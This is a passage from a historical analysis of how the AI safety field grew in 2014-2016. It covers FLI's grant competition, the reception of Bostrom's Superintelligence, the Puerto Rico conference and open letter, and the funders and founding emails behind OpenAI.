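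The moves to companies came later. FHI hired Jan Leike in 2016. By the time it reviewed the year, he had left for DeepMind but remained an FHI associate. Before Paul Christiano went to OpenAI, he wrote a paper with MIRI researchers and won an FLI grant as a researcher at Berkeley. Andrew Critch moved in the other direction, joining MIRI in September 2015.

The word "trained" fits some of these people better than others. Muehlhauser had run MIRI and Dewey had spent about three years at FHI, so both brought detailed knowledge of the field to grant-makers. Leike spent only months at FHI before DeepMind hired him. He was already an accomplished researcher in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and he won a best student paper prize at a leading conference in 2016. FHI gave him a post and contacts in AI safety, but he probably got most of his technical education elsewhere.

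The dates favour a supply-side explanation for the early moves. Before DeepMind announced any AlphaGo result, Ó hÉigeartaigh was already moving to Cambridge, Muehlhauser was at GiveWell and Dewey was working on FLI's competition. Leike joined DeepMind after the match in Seoul, and the availability of a researcher with FHI experience doesn't explain why DeepMind wanted a safety group.

### Recruits from mainstream AI

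Some of the most important people had never held a post at either institute. Russell was already an established professor when he opened his Berkeley centre. Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions before he joined OpenAI. Chris Olah worked on safety at Google Brain and Laurent Orseau at DeepMind.

Several of these researchers still had contact with the institutes. Ó hÉigeartaigh credited FHI's efforts to raise awareness with Russell's active involvement in AI risk. This was an institute's claim about its own achievements, but the dates are consistent with it. Russell gave the keynote at a conference FHI hosted in Oxford in September 2013, and he discussed Bostrom's paperclip argument with GiveWell in February 2014, months before *Superintelligence* came out. Amodei joined a conversation about MIRI's strategy in 2013. Orseau and Armstrong co-wrote a paper on how people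 could repeatedly interrupt a learning system without the system learning from the interruptions.

FHI and MIRI therefore influenced people beyond their own staff. But it is hard to know how much credit they deserve for the work of someone like Russell, who had the standing to found a centre without their help and may have reached similar conclusions alone.

### FLI's grant competition

FLI's 2015 competition tested how many other academics would work on AI safety if paid to. Soon after the Puerto Rico conference, FLI invited proposals, offering $6m from Musk's gift for research projects and AI policy centres. The competition covered a broad range of topics, including proofs that software meets its specification, human control of AI systems, legal liability, autonomous weapons and the effects of AI on jobs.

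FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, had expected the short notice and unusual topic to limit the response. Tegmark's *AI grant results* (2015) reported on 30 March that FLI had received about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100m. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts the sum at $105m, or about $350,000 per application. The total requested was 60 times what the whole field had spent in 2014.

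Expert reviewers (16, according to the annual report) judged the proposals in two rounds. They invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to submit full proposals by 17 May, and a panel met in late June to choose the winners. Amodei, who sat on the panel, had argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten of them advanced, and four won grants.

On 1 July FLI named 37 winning teams, about one in eight applicants. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, said the money would be paid out over three years and most projects would begin by September. The headline total of $7.1m included a contribution from Open Philanthropy. The individual awards listed in FLI's annual report add up to somewhat less.

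| Type of award | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | $4.76m |
| AI policy centre, under Bostrom | 1 | $1.50m |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45m |
| All awards | 37 | $6.70m |

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a third total, $6.5m. The differences are too small to matter here.

The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Russell for work on giving AI systems human values. Other winners included Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, who wanted AI systems to explain their decisions, and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State, who worked on detecting anomalies. Most grants were small. The average project received about $149,000 in total. Open Philanthropy was surprised that many three-year projects cost only about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect to pay for one graduate student.

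The way FLI ran the competition probably discouraged some good researchers. Open Philanthropy, which followed the process closely, reports that FLI told finalists they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000. FLI also capped overheads at 15%, and some applicants didn't know whether or when to negotiate this with their universities. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy thought the pressure on budgets might partly explain both these withdrawals and why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning.

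Open Philanthropy reviewed the results in April 2017, about a year and a half after the projects began. By then grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) counts 33 papers for 2017 alone, some of which may be among the 43. These totals show that the grantees were active but are weak evidence of whether their work made AI safer.

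Open Philanthropy's judgments of the projects are more useful, though it had not studied them in depth. Dewey thought four were especially likely to help the field grow. Open Philanthropy found nine others promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and doubted they would have happened without the competition. It thought at least some of the six policy and strategy projects would have gone ahead anyway, and it thought the same of eight grants to people or groups in the effective altruism community. Two further grants went to CFAR and a summer programme it ran.

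The review also found reason to worry that some academics had relabeled their existing research as AI safety without changing it. This is difficult to judge from a proposal. Long Ouyang's project, for example, concerned software that writes programs from a user's examples. A user who asks such software for a word beginning with "a" may get just the letter "a", which fits the request but isn't what the user wanted. Safety researchers worry about larger versions of this problem, but it is also an ordinary computer science problem that someone might study with no thought of catastrophe.

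### How scarce were trained people?

About 300 teams applied within roughly ten weeks, when MIRI and FHI together had about twelve researchers. That was too little time to train so many specialists. Many academics already had skills they could apply to AI safety, or at least to related problems, and were willing to do so for modest sums. A shortage of researchers trained at MIRI or FHI was therefore not the only thing limiting the field in 2014.

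AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui cannot have caused this response, because DeepMind announced it ten months after the applications arrived. Earlier progress in AI may have made academics more receptive, but the offer of money is a simpler explanation for why so many applied in those weeks.

The 300 applications are a poor measure of how many teams of capable safety researchers existed, because applying for a grant commits nobody to a change of career and the call covered subjects that many academics already studied. Open Philanthropy was impressed by the proposals overall, but found significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI's early estimate had led it to expect. Money could attract technical skill quickly, but people who could tell which projects addressed the danger were harder to find. Dewey's part in the competition suggests that experience at the older institutes was most useful for making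 that judgment.

The award list also helps estimate how many of the new posts went to people from the two institutes. Eight of the 37 awards went to researchers who worked at MIRI or FHI, were MIRI associates, or had written papers with MIRI's staff. These eight awards totalled about $2.25m, a third of the money, but two thirds of that went to Bostrom's centre. Outside the competition, Leike, Dewey, Beckstead, Muehlhauser and Ó hÉigeartaigh came from the institutes, while Amodei, Olah and Orseau did not. If each award counts as one post, the institutes filled 13 of the 45 posts, or 29%.

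This estimate is rough because it treats a part-time academic project as equal to a full-time job and leaves out company staff whose backgrounds are unclear. Without the academic awards, the share would be much higher, at five of eight, though the people in that group are prominent partly because of their ties to the older institutes. The pipeline probably supplied a small share of the technical researchers but a large share of the people who ran programmes and chose grants.

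### Did the moves to companies add anything?

Some of the growth in spending may have been the same people doing similar work at higher salaries, as Farquhar warned in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. But Farquhar's example of a tenfold rise in cost is too high for a typical researcher at either institute. FHI put the full cost of a researcher at about £77,000 a year in 2014, or roughly $128,000. MIRI's 2016 budget comes to $250,000 for each of its seven research fellows, although it also paid for workshops and other staff. At Farquhar's estimate of $300,000 for a company researcher, a move from either institute to a company would have multiplied the cost by 1.2 to 2.3.

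These moves also can't account for most of the increase in spending. Even if four people had moved and the companies had paid them for all of 2016, leaving out their combined cost of $1.2m would reduce the field's spending that year from $6.56m to $5.36m, still three times the 2014 figure.

The effect on research is harder to measure. Farquhar concedes that a researcher might conceivably be ten times more valuable at DeepMind than elsewhere, since companies build the systems that safety research is meant to improve. Researchers who left could also keep working with their old colleagues. In 2016, FHI and DeepMind held weekly technical safety meetings and monthly seminars.

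When a researcher moves between institutions, the field gains a researcher mainly if the old employer fills the vacancy. FHI still grew by a third in the year it hired and lost Leike. Even if nobody had replaced him, his move would have helped DeepMind form a safety group. Training at MIRI and FHI therefore probably explains more of the increase in the number of institutions than in the amount of research.

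## The reception of Bostrom's Superintelligence

Most people outside MIRI and FHI first encountered a full case for AI safety in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Oxford University Press published it in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September. Bostrom argues that once engineers build a machine about as capable as a person, it may soon improve its own design repeatedly, until nobody can control it. The mathematician I. J. Good had described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The machine could have almost any goal, since intelligence alone would not make it share human values. Almost any goal would give it reason to protect itself, gather resources and resist attempts to switch it off.

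In Bostrom's example, an AI managing a factory is given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and ends up turning everything into paperclips. GiveWell stressed in its 2015 overview of AI risk that the danger in such cases is that the AI does what its designers specified when they specified the wrong thing, not that it misunderstands them.

Bostrom thought human-level AI might arrive within years, later this century or not for centuries, and his argument does not depend on any recent AI result. The argument's spread therefore looks like a supply-side cause of the institutions' growth, unless people took the book seriously only because AI had begun to work.

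### How a book makes a subject respectable

Before 2014, an AI researcher who worried publicly about superintelligence risked looking foolish. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky began to hear from people in machine learning that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or reluctant to discuss it for fear of seeming unserious. Such silence can sustain itself, because people in a department who are privately worried may each take the others' silence as a sign that no sensible person agrees. A respectable public statement makes it easier for others to speak.

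A book also helps people who must justify a decision to somebody else. In 2013 a foundation officer proposing an AI safety grant would have had to rely mainly on blog posts and papers from two small institutes. A year later the officer could give the trustees a book by an Oxford professor, published by a leading university press. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), on a later book by Russell, Scott Alexander observed that such a book matters partly because its existence proves that top scientists consider AI safety worth writing about.

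Even critics of *Superintelligence* could add to its standing. Thomas Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was a former president. Their 2015 article *Rise of Concerns About AI* cited Bostrom and disputed the intelligence explosion, but also called for deeper study of whether people could lose control of AI systems. A student who wanted to work on that question could now point to Dietterich and Horvitz as well as Bostrom.

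### Endorsements and objections

Within six weeks of publication, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and the *Economist* had all reviewed the book. The science editor of the *Financial Times*, who wrote its review, thought Bostrom had shown that the risk from superintelligent machines was large enough for society to start preparing. The other two reviewers were more doubtful that such machines were near, but neither thought readers should dismiss the possibility.

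*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian 2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, calls *Superintelligence* a *New York Times* best-seller, though it ranked only 17th on the newspaper's list of best-selling science books for August 2014. Its prominent admirers mattered more than its sales. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August, writing that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 Bill Gates said on Reddit that he too was concerned about superintelligence, and in March he recommended the book at a conference in China. The moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered it important. Altman wrote in 2015 that it was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI, and by the end of that year he and Musk were backing OpenAI.

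However, some of this concern was older than the book. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) responded to news reports of warnings by Musk and Stephen Hawking. The report cited there is dated 21 June 2014, twelve days before the book came out. Hawking had also written an article with Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek that spring. University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) quotes their comparison of humanity to people who are told that aliens will arrive in a few decades and reply that they will leave the lights on.

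MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) suggested that Musk's and Hawking's remarks drew heavily on Bostrom's book. That may be true of the later remarks, but the earlier ones could have come from drafts or from conversations with people in the field, since both men advised the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Either way, the idea reached them through people who already worked on the problem, but the book itself deserves less credit than the order of the news coverage suggests.

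AI researchers were much less receptive. Khatchadourian found that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and another leading researcher compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, thought that talk of machines taking over added a layer of religion to an engineering subject. He argued that it encouraged researchers to promise too much, which had repeatedly led to disappointment and funding cuts. He also argued that it hid the work of the people whose data the programs used, such as the translators whose sentences train translation software.

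Lanier's essay opened a debate on the website Edge in November 2014, and Edge's editor linked the debate to Bostrom's book. Eighteen people joined in, but only a few were AI researchers. MIRI replied that some participants had probably not had time to read the book. Some of the early hostility was therefore a response to newspaper summaries of the argument.

Russell was the most important exception among AI academics, and he defended the argument in the Edge debate. But his contact with FHI went back to 2013, so his interest can't have begun with the book.

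### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI held its conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (Conn, 2015), written for FLI's own newsletter, reports that about 80 people attended. The organisers admitted no journalists and barred anyone from repeating a speaker's remarks without permission, so that researchers could talk freely about a subject that might embarrass them. FLI, CSER and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn supported the event.

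Nine of the eleven members of the scientific committee came from AI research or AI companies, including Russell, Horvitz, Peter Norvig of Google and all three founders of DeepMind. The programme, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), was much broader than Bostrom's book. After a morning of overviews, there were sessions on AI and the economy, how and when researchers might create human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Bostrom spoke in the intelligence explosion session, under the title "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", alongside Musk, Tallinn and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman. Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind.

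The book's success probably didn't prompt the conference. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that FLI had been planning the meeting for at least six months, so planning would have begun no later than the week the book came out. The praise that followed may have made it easier to persuade people to attend.

Each of the five main additions of 2015 and 2016 had a future leader at the conference. Tegmark ran FLI's grants, Musk and Ilya Sutskever helped found OpenAI, the philosopher Huw Price led the Leverhulme Centre, Russell opened the Berkeley centre, and Legg and Demis Hassabis were already running DeepMind. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, calls the conference a landmark, though Belfield worked at CSER, one of its sponsors. The overlap is impressive but hard to interpret, because FLI had invited prominent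 people whom it hoped to interest in safety, and several were interested already. Some of them would probably have founded something anyway. The conference could still show each of them how many of the others took the subject seriously.

### What the open letter committed people to

The conference also produced an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported on 11 January that more than 70 people had signed, including Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz, Norvig, DeepMind's founders, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also lists Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, among the prominent signatories. When AAAI's magazine printed it in the winter issue, nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter, and the total later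 passed 11,000. Later signatories included filmmakers, futurists and health-care professionals, so the total is not a count of experts.

The letter is short and mild. It begins with AI's successes in speech recognition, image classification and self-driving vehicles, and predicts that AI's effect on society will probably grow. The benefits could be huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty, so researchers should learn how to obtain them while avoiding "potential pitfalls". The signatories recommend more research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and their most specific demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The letter does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". An attached list of research priorities includes loss of control of advanced AI as one topic among many, along with law, economics and computer security.

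Someone who thought Bostrom was badly wrong could therefore sign the letter honestly, and several people did. Selman, who helped write it, told Popular Science that the letter was partly meant to calm the press. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and that a few people working on it would be enough. He was more concerned about ordinary systems that reach a goal in a way nobody intended. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) reports that LeCun, Bengio and both founders of the AI company Vicarious, who all signed, were not worried about superintelligence either. Etzioni also signed. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) rejected the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction because he thought it misrepresented the risks.

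Many newspapers nevertheless reported the letter as a warning of doom. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), themselves sceptical of such warnings, complained that the media had "grossly distorted" the letter.

The letter's breadth makes it poor evidence that AI researchers agreed with Bostrom, but probably made it more useful for founding institutions. It gave academics a milder description of the work, "robust and beneficial AI", which they could adopt without taking a position on existential risk. LeCun's signature probably did more than Bostrom's book to reassure computer scientists that they could do this work and keep their colleagues' respect. FLI's grant competition used the same broad agenda, and about 300 teams applied within weeks.

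It also helped that part of the AI establishment had studied the subject before. Horvitz and Selman had chaired an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009, which the letter cited as a precedent. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, recalls that few AI researchers were worried about safety at the start of 2015 and that this changed quickly. That account probably makes the change look more sudden than it was, because some of the most senior signatories had been willing to discuss the question for at least six years.

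### Karnofsky's missing counterarguments

The book's best-documented effect was on Karnofsky, who explained it in the AI risk section of Open Philanthropy's 2016 retrospective. From 2007 he accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible and wouldn't necessarily be friendly to people. But he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's argument, so he looked at who supported it and found almost nobody with relevant expertise. He considered this the most important fact about MIRI.

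He assumed that any subject this important should have a community of real experts, and MIRI's staff did not seem to him to be those experts. He also assumed that if the real experts said nothing in MIRI's favour, they probably had strong objections that they weren't bothering to state.

In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of MIRI. One of his objections was that MIRI seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an "agent", which chooses actions and carries them out in pursuit of a goal. He thought engineers might instead build "tools", programs that work out an answer and leave the decision to a person. Friends in technical jobs often found the distinction natural when he described it to them, and none of the MIRI supporters he asked could explain to his satisfaction why agents were likely.

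His confidence weakened once he got to know people in machine learning. Their colleagues ignored MIRI's concerns but didn't seem to have concrete reasons for rejecting them. In January 2014 he and his colleagues began a brief investigation of AI risk and interviewed several researchers. That June he said the lack of activity could reflect either justified confidence that nobody needed to act yet or neglect of something that might be worth doing. He guessed it was neglect, and hoped to make AI risk a priority if he was right.

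Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before it was published and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though Bostrom had stated it more clearly and carefully. He would have "strongly predicted" that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Russell agreed that giving AI systems the right values was a real problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and no AI researcher he came across used Karnofsky's own argument about tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues. He called the book and the reaction to it his "most dramatic update" on why experts had been silent.

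Karnofsky had two explanations for why experts had not rebutted the arguments of a small institute in Berkeley. They might have had a devastating reply but not bothered to publish it against such a small institute, or they might never have thought about the question. Their silence was consistent with both explanations, so it did not favor either. After Bostrom's widely praised *Superintelligence* made the same case, experts with a reply had a much better reason to publish it. Karnofsky saw no devastating reply, which made it more likely that experts had neglected the question.

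The conference strengthened this conclusion. Karnofsky's colleagues had paused their investigation when they heard about it, and sent Howie Lempel and the Stanford doctoral student Jacob Steinhardt to attend. Open Philanthropy described the result in early 2015 as "a major update". The letter had made it fairly clear that a wide variety of experts saw real risks in AI and thought research could help. Karnofsky later said that he had never read the letter as an endorsement of Bostrom. He was influenced by the absence of the strong objections he had expected, both in the letter and in reports from the meeting. He concluded that no academic field was the natural home of expertise on AI risk, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

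GiveWell regarded the Edge debate as broadly representative of the public case against Bostrom, but few AI researchers took part in it. GiveWell had also asked senior computer scientists for their objections, so its search was more thorough than the choice of Edge suggests. Still, Karnofsky had once felt unable to judge MIRI's argument, and he was now relying on his own judgment that its critics were unconvincing.

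Experts did have at least one technical objection. For many problems, the computing work required grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so a machine with far more power can solve only slightly larger ones. Selman argued that this would limit a machine's ability to improve itself, and Dietterich and Horvitz made a similar point. If they are right, an intelligence explosion is unlikely. But a machine could pursue a badly chosen goal without an intelligence explosion, and Dietterich and Horvitz still thought computer scientists must study loss of control, even if the risk was very small and far in the future. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore holds in a narrower form, that the experts had an argument against part of Bostrom's case but none against funding the research.

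GiveWell's reading of the letter is more questionable. It reasoned that if the signatories meant to support research on loss of control, that was a reason to take the problem seriously, and if they didn't, they had signed without looking closely, and the inattention of such people was itself a reason for concern. These inferences can both be correct only if a refusal to sign would have been reassuring. A well-explained refusal would have been, but researchers who refused because the subject seemed silly would have looked just as inattentive.

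The dates also limit how much the book can explain. Karnofsky had begun investigating six months before it appeared, and he already favoured the neglect explanation in June. The reception of *Superintelligence* made him confident enough to act on a view he was already moving towards. His other reasons included better management at MIRI and, as a secondary factor, what he had learned about deep learning.

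### Was it the book or the moment?

MIRI had been making much the same argument since the early 2000s with little success, so something besides the message must have changed by 2014. Perhaps readers trusted an Oxford professor and a university press more than a small institute, or perhaps Bostrom wrote better. Or perhaps progress in AI had made readers more willing to listen to anyone who raised the subject.

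Two earlier books help distinguish between these possibilities. Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008 and which included a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, made a case similar to Bostrom's in *Our Final Invention*, which a commercial publisher released in October 2013.

| Book | Year | Academic author and press | After deep learning's success in 2012 | Response |
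|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Catastrophic Risks* | 2008 | Yes | No | MIRI still lacked impressive endorsements in 2012 |
| *Our Final Invention* | 2013 | No | Yes | Some favourable press |
| *Superintelligence* | 2014 | Yes | Yes | Press, billionaires, philosophers, a few AI academics |

The 2008 book had Bostrom's name and the same publisher as *Superintelligence* but did not make AI safety respectable, which counts against the idea that prestige was enough. Progress in AI doesn't seem to have been enough either. Barrat's book came out only nine months before Bostrom's, when AI was at nearly the same stage, yet Karnofsky doesn't mention it among the things that changed his mind. Taken at face value, these cases suggest that the argument needed both a respectable author and a receptive audience.

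The comparison is rough, however, because AI was one of many dangers in the 2008 book, and a single chapter can't make the case as fully as a whole book. Barrat also helped prepare readers for Bostrom's argument, which made Bostrom's task easier. Musk's support may have mattered more than who wrote the book or when it appeared. At least one earlier warning from a prestigious author had also failed to produce an AI safety field. Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, warned about the dangers of new technology in *Our Final Hour* in 2003, though AI was not his main subject.

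The reasons people gave at the time tended to concern progress in AI. The letter said that such progress made research on AI's benefits and risks "timely". *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz 2015), written two weeks after the letter, attributed the new worries to the growing effectiveness and ubiquity of AI. Khatchadourian suggested that the book struck a nerve perhaps because the field had recently made striking advances. But Dietterich and Horvitz illustrated this progress with route planning, search engines and telephone assistants, which had entered daily life over many years. In their October article they added that researchers had made "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence. It is hard to see this slow accumulation of useful products as the sudden shock that a strong demand-side explanation needs. AlphaGo's victories came too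 late to have contributed.

MIRI's income, however, offers some weak evidence that Bostrom's book mattered. If progress in AI had made people receptive to the argument from any source, MIRI's income should have risen before the book appeared. Instead, MIRI raised slightly less in 2014 than in 2013, then about 27% more in 2015. The evidence is weak because MIRI's donors were mostly not AI researchers, and because one large gift can change a small institute's total.

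Private correspondence would provide better evidence. Replies to FLI's invitations in the second half of 2014 would show whether the people who accepted mentioned the book, a recent AI result or just the names of other guests. Letters and emails from Musk, Gates and Altman could show what first led them to read Bostrom. The most useful evidence would be answers from the same AI researchers, surveyed about the risk in 2012, June 2014 and 2015. If their views had changed mostly before July 2014, progress in AI would be the likelier cause, and if they had changed mostly afterward, the credit would belong mainly to the book and the conference.

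## Technology fortunes: Musk, Tallinn, Thiel and the OpenAI pledges

Some of the people who took up Bostrom's argument could afford to found institutions. Musk paid for FLI's grants and backed OpenAI. Two other technology investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, had already supported MIRI for years.

Musk, Tallinn and Thiel all grew rich from internet companies. AI safety may have grown because newly rich founders were looking for a cause, and a danger that came from computers appealed to people who understood them. In that case, each man should have started giving soon after he sold his company. Or the money may have been available for years before anyone made the case for AI safety to them, in which case each should have started giving soon after he met someone who already worked on the problem.

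### Thiel and Tallinn

Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal and became rich when eBay bought it in 2002. In 2006 he offered MIRI $100,000 to match other people's donations. *Timeline of AI safety* names him and Tallinn as key funders of the field's early organisations up to 2012.

MIRI had a different purpose when Thiel took an interest in it. Until 2006 it told the American tax authorities that its mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and it had close ties to transhumanism. A donor might have supported it because he wanted superintelligence, not because he feared it. Thiel seems to have stopped giving after 2015, just as the field was gaining money and respectability and moving away from transhumanism. He was still a billionaire and AI was advancing quickly, so neither a lack of money nor slow progress in AI explains why he stopped. He may have liked the field less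 once it focused on the dangers of AI.

Tallinn made his money in 2005, when eBay bought Skype. He met Yudkowsky in 2009, after reading his essays, and became a donor to MIRI. He then helped found CSER in 2012 and FLI in 2014. He began giving to OpenAI later, and OpenAI listed him among its new donors when it announced that Musk was leaving its board.

Both men had money for about four years before they are known to have supported AI safety, and Tallinn met Yudkowsky first. This fits the idea that the cause attracted people who were already rich. Tallinn's grants, many of them for AI safety, rose to between $15m and $20m in 2021, mostly because the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum had risen and he had made a pledge the year before. The price of Ethereum doesn't reflect how capable AI is, so this was a supply-side increase.

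Thiel's and Tallinn's donations to MIRI can't have paid for much of the growth in 2015 and 2016, because MIRI's income from all donors rose by only about $340,000 in 2015. Their support mattered more for helping to keep MIRI open when hardly anyone else would fund it. By the time richer donors arrived, MIRI had staff, a research programme and a decade of written arguments.

### Musk's gift to FLI

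Musk had also been rich since the sale of PayPal, but he didn't make his first large gift to AI safety until 13 years later. Conn recalls that he announced it at the end of the Puerto Rico conference. FLI used most of it for the grant competition it ran that year. The gift was $10m, nearly six times what the whole field had spent in 2014.

Musk said he gave FLI the money because AI might be humanity's "biggest existential threat". By then he had read Bostrom and was advising CSER. The gift showed few signs of rivalry with Google, since FLI could spend it on researchers at any university or institute and none of it went towards building a competitor.

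The donations may also have changed opinions about AI risk. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from September 2016, argued that large, well-publicised gifts would make it harder to dismiss the subject with jokes about *The Terminator*. Donations can thus increase the supply of accepted ideas, which can attract more funding.

AlphaGo came too late to have caused the gift. An earlier DeepMind result is harder to rule out, because Musk had invested in the company.

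### How OpenAI began

Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, a compilation on Less Wrong, puts them in order. The emails give much more precise dates for the decisions than the announcement does.

Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he ran, might begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would be paid as if they had joined a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

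By 24 June Altman had a plan for a group of seven to ten people to try to create the first general AI and use it to give power to individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern the project: Musk, Gates, Altman, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation was then considering AI risk as a cause. Musk agreed to everything the same evening.

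OpenAI's funding came last. On 22 November Greg Brockman, who was recruiting the staff, sent Musk a draft announcement. Brockman and Altman planned to raise $100m. Musk replied that this would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should announce a $1bn commitment. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide," he wrote. OpenAI announced the $1bn figure on 11 December.

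| Date | Step | Known AlphaGo results at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2015 | Altman proposes a rival to Google | None |
| 24 June 2015 | Musk agrees to the plan | None |
| 22 November 2015 | Musk offers to guarantee $1bn | Win over Fan Hui, known only in and around DeepMind |
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI announces its plans | The same |
| 22 February 2016 | Musk tells Brockman to raise pay offers | Fan Hui result public since 27 January |

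Altman and Musk had therefore settled on the project about four months before AlphaGo beat the professional player Fan Hui. The match could have influenced the size of the pledge, since Musk made it afterward and may have heard the result privately. But none of the founders' published emails from 2015 mentions Go, and Musk explained the figure by citing Google's and Facebook's spending.

### Fear of Google and fear of AI

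In his first email, Altman worried that AI would be dangerous whoever built it and that Google would build it. These two worries can lead to very different institutions. A donor with only the first might fund safety research at any university, as Musk did through FLI. A donor with the second has a reason to found a competing laboratory, even though another competitor may speed up AI development.

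Musk testified in 2026 that he had once asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes Musk as saying that this insult was the reason OpenAI exists, and that he chose an open-source nonprofit because it would be the opposite of Google. The Journal's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* adds a less personal motive. Musk recalled that Google then had all the money, computers and talent in AI, with "no counterbalance".

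The dates don't fit the story of the insult very well. *The New York Times* placed the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, after he had agreed to Altman's plan. His biographer Walter Isaacson dated it to 2013, about two years before Altman wrote to Musk. On either date, the quarrel could have strengthened Musk's distrust of Google, but it probably wasn't the immediate cause of OpenAI's founding. Altman, who proposed the project, doesn't mention the quarrel in his emails.

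It also helped Musk's case to testify that the charitable mission was the whole point of the project, because he was accusing OpenAI of abandoning it. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, had the opposite interest and portrayed Musk as caring mainly about being in charge, telling jurors that he wanted "the keys to the kingdom", according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'*. One reader of the email archive similarly suggested that people like Musk and Altman tend to believe they can do the most important thing better than anyone else, and would have found some reason to start their own laboratory.

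The emails suggest a mixture of these motives. Safety was part of the plan from the beginning. In November 2015 Altman proposed rules requiring the consent of OpenAI's board before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity. But the founders wrote much more about hiring. On the day of the launch Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had recruited, and Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

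In January 2016, someone wrote to Musk warning that publishing AI research openly might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. The founders had considered the risk, but in the short run they gave more weight to competing for staff.

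OpenAI's funders probably cared about the outcome because they were concerned about AI, and chose what kind of institution to build because they were concerned about Google. They would have had less reason to choose a nonprofit if AI hadn't worried them, and they might have given more money to FLI if Google hadn't.

Fear of Google is hard to classify as a cause. Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 raised the perceived need for a rival by changing who owned the technology, without any new AI result. But people fear a competitor's lead only if the competitor seems to be making progress, so this fear must have rested partly on a judgment about AI's progress.

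### An alarm in February 2016

That judgment is clearer after the founding. On 19 February 2016, about three weeks after DeepMind published its win over Fan Hui, Musk told his colleagues that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" was rising every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years. On 22 February he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and was "obviously making major progress".

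The timing makes it likely that the Go result contributed, although Musk didn't name AlphaGo in these passages and the counteroffers in December had already made DeepMind seem threatening. This is still fairly good evidence of a demand-side effect on a major donor.

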